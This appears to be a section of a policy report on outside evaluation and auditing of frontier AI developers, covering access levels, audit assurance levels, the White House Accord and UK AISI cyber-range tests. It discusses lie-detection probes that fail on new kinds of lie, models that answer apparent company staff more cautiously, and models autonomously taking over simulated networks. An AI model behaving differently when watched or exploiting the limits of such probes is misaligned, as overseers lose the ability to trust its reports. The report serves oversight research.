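When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside evaluators had, as far as the public knew, mainly black-box access to the leading closed models. Casper and colleagues objected that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none, because countless other inputs remain untried. An evaluator with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using an open model whose internals they could see, and then tried them on the closed models. Evaluators without access to a closed model's internals can do the same, but an attack developed on an open model may not work on the closed one.

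Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone who publishes audit results should state what access the auditors had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a more careful case for queries, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system behaves, work on models of any design, and require the developer to reveal less than deeper access would. This view is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, because a minimum may not be enough. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more.

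### Three levels for dangerous capabilities

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels to define it. They treat access to the model, information about it and evaluation time as separate resources.

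| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to checkpoints and a version without safeguards; written reasoning | Outline of the training data; system prompt (the model's standing instructions); whether internal tests agree; details of safeguards | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the responses of safety classifiers | Adds tool settings and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 |
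| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for a minor update, AL2 for a model with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for when the release decision depends on the result. They think developers could provide AL2 now. Matching the levels to the Code is their own interpretation, and they accept that others may read it differently.

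The 20 days come from the Code, which treats that as enough for most evaluations. Developers have often allowed less. UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that test fell short of even AL1. METR had four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues, who had only public information, knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, or of any outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They may have missed confidential arrangements.

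With three weeks or less, evaluators usually rely on existing tests and find only the more obvious problems. Deeper access can partly make up for the lack of time. For example, if evaluators can see the probability of each word the model might write next, they can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for one to appear. Other forms of access take more time to use, so a thousand pages of internal reports would be of little help to a team that has five days.

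### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how far one resource can replace another. In their framework, an auditor wants to know a property ψ of a model, such as whether its reply is a lie. The auditor collects information S and feeds it to a probe h, a small neural network that turns it into an estimate, h(S). Three resources limit the probe:

- Access, ℓ, determines how much of the model's internal computation S includes.
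- Data, n, is the number of queries, not the model's training data.
- Compute, p, is the number of parameters in the probe.

For each combination, Goyal and colleagues train probes of various designs and record the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). Combinations with the same score form a level curve. If a curve runs from high access with few queries to low access with many, the two resources are "fungible": an auditor can substitute one for the other. P is a lower bound, because a better method might score higher with the same resources.

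The first experiment used 1,650 small classifiers that make yes-or-no predictions about members of two groups. The auditor had to estimate the gap between the groups' average predictions using 4 to 100 queries. With medium-sized or larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends on the outputs, which the auditor can already see.

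Access mattered much more in the second experiment, in which a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08. Among the hidden layers, which are the stages of computation between input and output, the last added 0.06 and the first 0.05. A government that suspects a developer of faking responses therefore gains little by asking for more of them.

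The third experiment used the probes to look for lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows average AUROC.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Probes given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The benefit also depended on the model. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule based on one model may not suit another.

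All these scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie. On one kind they did no better than chance, and extra access sometimes made them worse, probably because they had learned details specific to the training examples. An evaluator looking for deception in an unreleased model will rarely have thousands of examples already labelled as lies, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic guide.

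The study gives good reason to specify queries and compute along with access, but its numbers are not ready for use in regulation. The first two experiments used tiny networks, and none of the three tested a dangerous capability. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary fine-tuning or access to documents, which may matter more when the question is whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Where the evaluator works

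Remote access is the least disruptive arrangement. The weights stay on the developer's servers, evaluators work through an interface, and a log records what they did. Casper and colleagues describe what they call "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any calculation on the model's internals but cannot copy the weights. Evaluators could first write and debug their tests on a mock model. Such an interface is hard to design because some combinations of internal data would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights. The developer can also see the test questions in the log.

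Evaluators can instead work in a secure room at the company, with temporary accounts and no wireless connections for their own devices. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture could hinder white-box tests, because evaluators need to know which part of a network the activations come from.

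A government could also hold a copy of the weights and run tests that the developer cannot watch. The hardware would be affordable. A model with one terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 H100 chips, so two standard eight-chip servers could load it, though a large test would need more. The federal research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors could keep the copy. But a second copy would create another target for theft, and officials would still need the developer's software and advice to get the model's best performance. Secure enclaves, protected hardware that hides what it is processing, might eventually let each side keep its secrets, but Charnock and colleagues consider them too cumbersome for routine use at present.

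### A four-week test, and a two-week one

Suppose an institute tests a model's hacking ability on 50 tasks. It allows 20 attempts at each task with safeguards and 20 without, or 2,000 in all, and uses another 2,000 to try out prompts and tools. If each of the 4,000 attempts takes two million tokens, the total is 8×10⁹ tokens. A model with 5×10¹¹ active parameters needs about 10¹² operations per token, so the test takes 8×10²¹ FLOP. An H100 running at 10 per cent of its peak speed would need about 22,000 hours, costing $67,000 at $3 an hour. A developer with 100,000 such chips could do the same computation in 13 minutes.

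Four testers working for 20 business days add 80 staff days, or about $80,000 if each tester costs $250,000 a year. This brings the cost of the test to about $147,000. The $400,000 that CAISI may have had for each evaluation would pay for two tests of this size, but not the three needed to cover cyberattack, biology and chemistry at this depth.

| Stage | Days in a 20-day test | Days in a 10-day test |
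|---|---|---|
| Connect the model to tools and check the set-up | 3 | 3 |
| Elicitation on practice tasks | 6 | 2 |
| Main attempts | 6 | 2 |
| Read transcripts, then repair and rerun faulty tasks | 3 | 1 |
| Write up and discuss the findings | 2 | 2 |

Setup and write-up take five days regardless of the schedule, so halving it from 20 days to ten cuts the time for everything else by two-thirds, from 15 days to five. If the number of attempts falls in proportion, the model gets about seven tries at each task instead of 20. For a task on which it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success drops from 64 per cent to 30 per cent.

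The institute could recover the lost attempts by running more of them at once, if the developer allowed it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets improved results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but helped less on a test of defensive investigation, where agents often spent the extra money after they had already missed the key evidence. The study applied lower budget limits to runs that had already finished, and an institute could do the same to report how much it would have missed with half the money.

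Extra chips cannot fully replace elicitation time, because testers need the results of one round to plan the next. Suppose six days of elicitation produce better tools, which raise the model's success rate on a hard task from 5 to 15 per cent. Seven attempts with those tools would have a 68 per cent chance of revealing the ability, slightly higher than 20 attempts without them. If time is short, an institute may do better to keep its elicitation days and make fewer attempts. The 30-day maximum under Executive Order 14409 includes about 21 business days, so a company that offers much less time is probably asking for a shallow test.

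### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about leaks. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size, a helpful-only version could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and a list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help criminals. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than evaluators, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. They concede that companies may find it harder to enforce rules against leaks on evaluators than on their own staff.

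Evaluators can reduce the risk through their own security. METR (2026) reports that it asks staff to confirm new logins, escalates alerts unresolved after 12 hours, and tests its security at least once a year. For the most sensitive material, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) showing it on site to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. An evaluator who receives a summary has to trust the system that wrote it, which is a problem if the developer supplied that system. Despite these risks, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier evaluations.

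Outside tests also take time from staff preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms, so the company does not have to negotiate each test from scratch. This reduces administrative work, but engineers still have to build a secure interface and answer technical questions. That would be harder for small developers than for OpenAI or Google.

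The cost of delay is harder to avoid. Four weeks may be worth far more than $147,000 to a company racing a competitor, and the model may change so much in that time that the results no longer describe the released version. Developers could address both problems by giving evaluators a late checkpoint while post-training continues. The evaluators would do most of their elicitation on the checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final model. If the scores differed substantially, the developer would have to postpone the release or go ahead with an incomplete test.

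## What would an audit of a developer's own safety procedures check?

An auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety rules by comparing its stated precautions with its records, its employees' accounts and the results of repeated tests. The audit doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, so a company with a dangerous model can pass if it guards the model as it says it does.

An auditor would need different evidence for each procedure. To check how a company protects a model's weights, the auditor would ask who is allowed to copy them and search the access logs for copies made by anyone else. For internal deployment, the auditor would check which models the staff and their agents use, and with what permissions. For incident handling, the auditor could pick ten past alerts and trace each from the alarm to the repair. Red-teamers' contracts, hours and transcripts show how hard they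 tried and whether the system card omits any failures. The minutes of a release decision show whether executives had the test results when they made it.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out how private auditors could do this work under public supervision. Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably gain work if audits became compulsory.

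To check the list, they reviewed the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The four categories covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. This suggests that the list covers visible accidents well, but it is weaker evidence that the list covers theft or internal misuse, which companies can keep out of a public database.

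The paper's main argument for auditing the whole company is that an auditor can be right about one part and still misjudge the company. It calls this an "abstraction error" and describes four ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the flagship model while a research model with fewer restrictions runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter, a system prompt or the model's access to tools after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product.
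- Each component is safe alone, but an agent that combines them can do harm.
- The public interface is well defended, but the servers that hold the weights are not.

Auditors would examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They would check the hardware because a company that cannot account for its chips may not know everything its staff are running, or may be hiding a training run.

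### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor may miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; written statements by the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
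| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; full accounts of computing use; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
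| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of chips; several independent teams; short-notice visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 relies largely on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers evidence directly but still assumes that the company is not actively lying. Only the two highest levels are designed to catch deliberate deception, which matters if a government expects a company to cheat. The paper suggests that AAL-4 might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

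The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It counts METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first AAL-1 audits. It projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. The cost estimate for AAL-4 looks low, since several teams would have to make surprise visits, watch every important system and take chips apart to look for tampering.

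An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state which model version and settings each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse when these change significantly. Under this proposal, auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, respond to each release or serious incident, and use software to watch for smaller changes in between. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

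### Following one claim

Suppose a system card states that "the model was tested without safeguards before release". An auditor would first establish which safeguards were removed and which version of the model was tested. Read loosely, the statement would be true even if the company had switched off its classifiers but left the refusal training in place, or had tested a checkpoint three weeks older than the model it released.

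The test logs should identify the checkpoint, the safeguards that were off, and the date and number of attempts. The auditor compares the checkpoint with the one in the release records, and the test dates with the date of the release decision in the minutes. If executives approved the release on 30 August and the tests ended on 2 September, the company finished testing the model before releasing it but after deciding to release it.

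Auditors can also check the company's claims against its computing records. Suppose the company says it made 1,000 attempts at hacking tasks. If each attempt used as much computation as one in the four-week test above, the total would be about 5,600 hours on an H100 chip. If the records show only 500 chip-hours for the test, the company probably made far fewer attempts than it says, or much shorter ones.

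The auditor then interviews the engineer who ran the test, the head of red-teaming and the executive who approved the release, preferably separately. The auditor can ask which tests they had no time to run and who could have stopped the release. If the engineer remembers a failed run that is missing from the logs, the auditor can investigate the gap.

Finally, the auditor repeats part of the test. Suppose the auditor picks ten tasks at random, on which the company recorded 20 successes in 200 attempts, and runs them again with the same checkpoint and tools. Chance alone could easily produce 24 successes. The standard deviation of the difference between two such runs is at most about six, so 45 successes would need another explanation. The company may have tested a weaker version or elicited the model's abilities poorly.

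If everything matches, an auditor at AAL-2 can report that the company ran the test as described and had the results when it decided to release the model. The auditor still cannot rule out an unrecorded test with worse results. Ruling that out would require complete and trustworthy logs, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at the higher levels.

Sampling causes a similar problem in the rest of the audit. Suppose a company made 40 exceptions to its safety rules in a year, and four lacked proper approval. An auditor who checks ten at random has a 30 per cent chance of missing all four. Checking 20 cuts that chance to 5 per cent. With so few exceptions, the auditor might as well read all 40, but nobody can read every log a frontier developer produces.

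### Interviews and safety cases

Governments could also interview developers' staff without carrying out a full audit. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues proposed that officials regularly interview people at frontier AI companies about capabilities and risks. These interviews would be semi-structured, so the interviewer would prepare questions but could follow up on unexpected answers. A researcher may expect a jump in capability months before anyone tests for it, and could say so in an interview without writing a report.

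Interviews cost little, but officials can't check the answers without seeing records. Staff may be afraid to criticise their employer, especially with a company lawyer present, and most know only their own part of a project. An interview programme would therefore need to offer confidentiality and protection against retaliation, and to include people from several teams. It would work best alongside an audit, so that officials could check surprising answers against documents and ask the writers of puzzling documents to explain them.

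Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers access to people more important than access to documents. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), reports his view that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. An auditor who cannot ask which documents matter will waste most of the available time, but Chiodo's claim is an exaggeration, since a good index and a few release files would tell an auditor a lot.

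A safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe, can provide such a guide. A developer might argue that its model is safe to release because it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. This argument depends on the test without safeguards, so the auditor should concentrate on it. If the model succeeds in that test, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop attackers and that nobody can steal the weights. The auditor then has to test the safeguards and inspect the company's security. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to verify most or all of a safety case at AAL-2.

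A safety case is also an argument by an interested party. An auditor who checks only the steps in the company's written argument may miss a danger the company left out, such as an agent with access to the training systems. The paper therefore argues that auditors should be free to choose their own methods and to widen their inquiries as they go.

### State audit laws

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. A yearly audit suits security and governance, which change fairly slowly. It is too infrequent to inform most release decisions, since a developer may release several models between audits.

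California has started by creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Governor Newsom signed the laws that create it, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. SB 813 would originally have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence in some lawsuits.

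Legal protection of that kind would give companies equally strong reasons to seek an audit and to look for an easy one. Brundage and colleagues warn that almost everyone would be worse off if companies received a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

Illinois will require developers to undergo audits. California will vet auditors, but SB 53 does not require developers to hire them. Some federal drafts, including the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), also contain audit provisions.

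### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can watch decisions as the company makes them, whereas an annual auditor has to reconstruct them afterwards. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed embedding outside evaluators in companies to confirm the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have the right to publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary, privileged or security-sensitive material, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

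Anthropic's pledge led within weeks to its arrangement with METR. The arrangement has some features of an AAL-3 audit, such as continuing access, but it limits what METR can examine. OpenAI has made its own promise. It also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would embed outside evaluators in frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

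Critics worry that evaluators who share an office with the staff will become reluctant to criticise them. Chiodo told Krywko that the evaluators would go to Friday drinks and make friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expected redactions to follow political and commercial interests. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each rotation would remove someone who had just learned how the company works. Letting someone outside the company rule on disputed redactions would also help.

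Evaluators who use staff accounts may not see the answers that ordinary users get. Researchers at Transluce found that models adapted their answers to who the user appeared to be. The average effect was small, but answers to apparent AI company employees tended to be more cautious. An embedded evaluator should therefore compare a model's behavior with staff and with ordinary users.

### The White House Accord

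On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Microsoft, which has an evaluation agreement with CAISI, was not among the signatories. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the four "layers of controls and audits":

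- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work "as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

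This resembles the way large companies oversee their accounts, and it gives an outside auditor access to directors who can overrule the chief executive. The weakness is that controls can work "as intended" and still be inadequate. An auditor could confirm that an alarm goes off when the company intended, even if the company set it to go off too late. To judge whether the controls are good enough, the auditor needs a standard from outside the company.

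The Accord leaves that standard to the companies, which promised to meet regularly to develop it. It names no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

On 3 December, administration officials and the six companies agreed on a timetable, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

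The deadline for hiring auditors awkwardly falls a month before the deadline for the standards. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have only 31 days before the board committee is due to meet. By then, the committee could approve an audit plan, but it could hardly review a thorough audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the companies have no deadline for completing an audit and face no clear penalty for missing the other deadlines.

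The government may still want to check the audit results. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's AI task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", he said, according to MeriTalk. The Accord does not entitle officials to see an audit report.

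### Accountants, nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Other industries have long let outsiders examine sensitive records. Their arrangements differ mainly in who employs the examiner and what happens when the examiner finds a problem.

| | Employer | Who pays | Presence | Response to a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | Private accounting firm | The audited company | Mostly around the annual accounts | Refuses to give a clean opinion |
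| Resident nuclear inspector | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mainly operators, through fees to the regulator | Daily, at the plant | Regulator can order a shutdown |
| Bank examiner | Government regulator or central bank | Often banks, through fees to the regulator | Continuous at the largest banks | Regulator can order changes or impose fines |
| Embedded AI evaluator | Outside organisation that the developer invites | Varies; evaluators rely on philanthropy and company payments | Continuous | Publishes findings, within agreed limits |

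Financial auditing shows that private firms can review a company's secrets without regularly leaking them. But Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both collapsed after auditors had approved their false accounts. Brundage and colleagues add that the public expects an audit to rule out fraud, while auditors promise less than that. A government that called an AAL-1 review an "audit" without explaining the term would risk the same misunderstanding.

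Resident nuclear inspectors are a closer precedent for embedded evaluators because they watch daily operations. They work for the regulator, which moves them to another plant after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. But they apply detailed technical rules to a plant whose design changes slowly. An AI inspector would have to judge a model that changes every few weeks, with far fewer rules to apply.

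Bank examiners have a more similar job, since they judge management and risk as well as physical equipment. Their record also shows the limits of access. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers had, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had noticed many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

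Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) likewise argues that outside testers cannot change AI companies' behaviour without other tools, citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, as Broadband Breakfast reports. An audit could still be useful without such tools, because customers and insurers might avoid a company that failed one. But they would have to hear about the failure, and a customer with no good alternative might stay anyway.

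### Who pays the auditor?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Making the fee independent of the result does not solve this, because the auditor still wants next year's contract. An unpaid evaluator may also hesitate to offend a company that controls access to its next model.

Financial auditors limit this pressure by avoiding heavy dependence on one client, often defined as 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A specialist AI auditor would struggle to meet either limit. If one firm audited all six companies that signed the Accord, charged them equally and did no other work, each would provide almost 17 per cent of its income. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may need other lines of business. Large accounting firms have many other clients, but they would have to bring in AI specialists.

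Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead. Insurers have good reason to want accurate findings because they would pay for some of the damage, though many are trying to exclude AI from their policies. A levy would be simpler. If AAL-2 audits cost $1 million each, auditing six companies would take $6 million a year, which is little for an industry that spends billions on single projects. A public body could collect the money and assign the auditors. Little evidence exists on how well these alternatives work, and the paper recommends research rather than a particular funding arrangement.

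An auditor may be biased by owning shares in the company, having worked there recently or hoping to work there soon. The paper proposes that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the companies they audit, that conflicts of interest be published, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Recent employees of AI companies could still help as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, because a complete ban would exclude many of the people who understand the systems.

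### Are there enough auditors, and what would they audit against?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. At $250,000 per employee, a $1 million audit pays for four people for a year, so auditing six companies would take about 24 people. Finding that many does not look impossible, but it is difficult because each team needs experts in cybersecurity, biology, machine learning and corporate governance, and Chiodo argues that the team must match the developer's staff role for role.

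His standard is probably too strict, since a financial auditor does not need a counterpart for every salesperson. But an auditor who has never run a large reinforcement-learning job could miss the obvious place to hide a bad result. The paper suggests recruiting from universities and letting lead auditors hire specialist subcontractors. It also warns that suddenly requiring audits by law could encourage firms to produce many poor ones, which supports a delay like the one in Illinois.

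Auditors also lack an agreed standard for judging a developer's safety procedures. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as independence, access and disclosure of conflicts. It helps readers judge the evaluator, but does not settle how secure a developer's servers should be or how much risk is acceptable. In California and New York, an auditor would largely hold each company to the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a company that promises little would pass easily.

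A paper that Bogen co-wrote for CDT in September 2026 raises the related concern that industry proposals for audits mostly address catastrophic risks and may therefore miss harm to civil rights and liberties. The four categories in *Frontier AI Auditing* are broader than most, but they do not name discrimination. Adding it would cover harm that people already suffer, but auditors would need evidence from many individual uses of a model, as well as different skills. Separate audits might work better than a single very broad audit.

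### Who licenses the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues favour an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse. The new body would write standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw the credentials of auditors whose work was poor. The government would approve its standards, but the body would be a non-profit, so it could pay higher salaries than a government agency. Most of the accounting board's members must come from outside the profession it regulates, and Brundage and colleagues also want substantial representation on the new body from outside the AI and auditing industries.

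Another proposal would create an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, examines them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. An AI equivalent could hire experts quickly and revise its standards as models changed. It could also give the meetings promised in the Accord a legal basis, which might ease the antitrust problem.

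The comparison with FINRA is weakest on the number of members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can easily control it. A frontier AI body might have six members, and any of them could threaten to leave if membership were voluntary. The CDT paper warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Six companies could write standards that suit their own methods and that a start-up could not afford to meet.

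Compulsory membership and government approval of the rules would reduce these dangers, as they do for brokers. Giving developers only a minority of board seats would also help, though the organization would then look much more like the accounting board than an industry club.

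## What has outside access revealed so far?

Most published findings about unreleased or restricted models concern cyberattacks, and most come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart, now CAISI, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to UK AISI's index of publications. CAISI has since published few of its results on American models, so the British reports are the main public evidence of what government testers find when a developer gives them access.

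### Attacks on simulated networks

In The Last Ones, a UK AISI test, a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

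The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say how it would fare against good defences. The model's failure on a second network, Cooling Tower, was also hard to interpret, because AISI had designed that network to test attacks on industrial equipment and the model got stuck in the ordinary IT systems.

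*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An official who relied on the April result would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name. Between the two Mythos tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. It passed 71.4 per cent of single expert-level tasks, though, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

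In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The institute could not tell whether the two models marked a new trend or a single jump.

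UK AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, over five months with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to the target, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route. UK AISI expected no public model to solve it in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presented the results for three OpenAI models, all tested with their cyber safeguards off. Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run.

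| Model | Simulated network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

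Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At these prices, an attacker with a copy of the model without safeguards could try to breach hundreds of companies for less than a skilled hacker's annual salary.

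The result is less impressive than it first appears because a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start. They had no login credentials, but they skipped much of the work of breaking in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI will correct this and test models from both outside and inside the network. The range also had automated protection but no security staff, one standard Windows defence was off, and the network was small, with no cloud services. But better tools or a human partner might have improved the models' results.

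Irregular, a private security company, tested GPT-6 Astra against current commercial software and hardware, also without planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in capability. This makes it less likely that the models succeeded on Zero Energy only because that range was flawed.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

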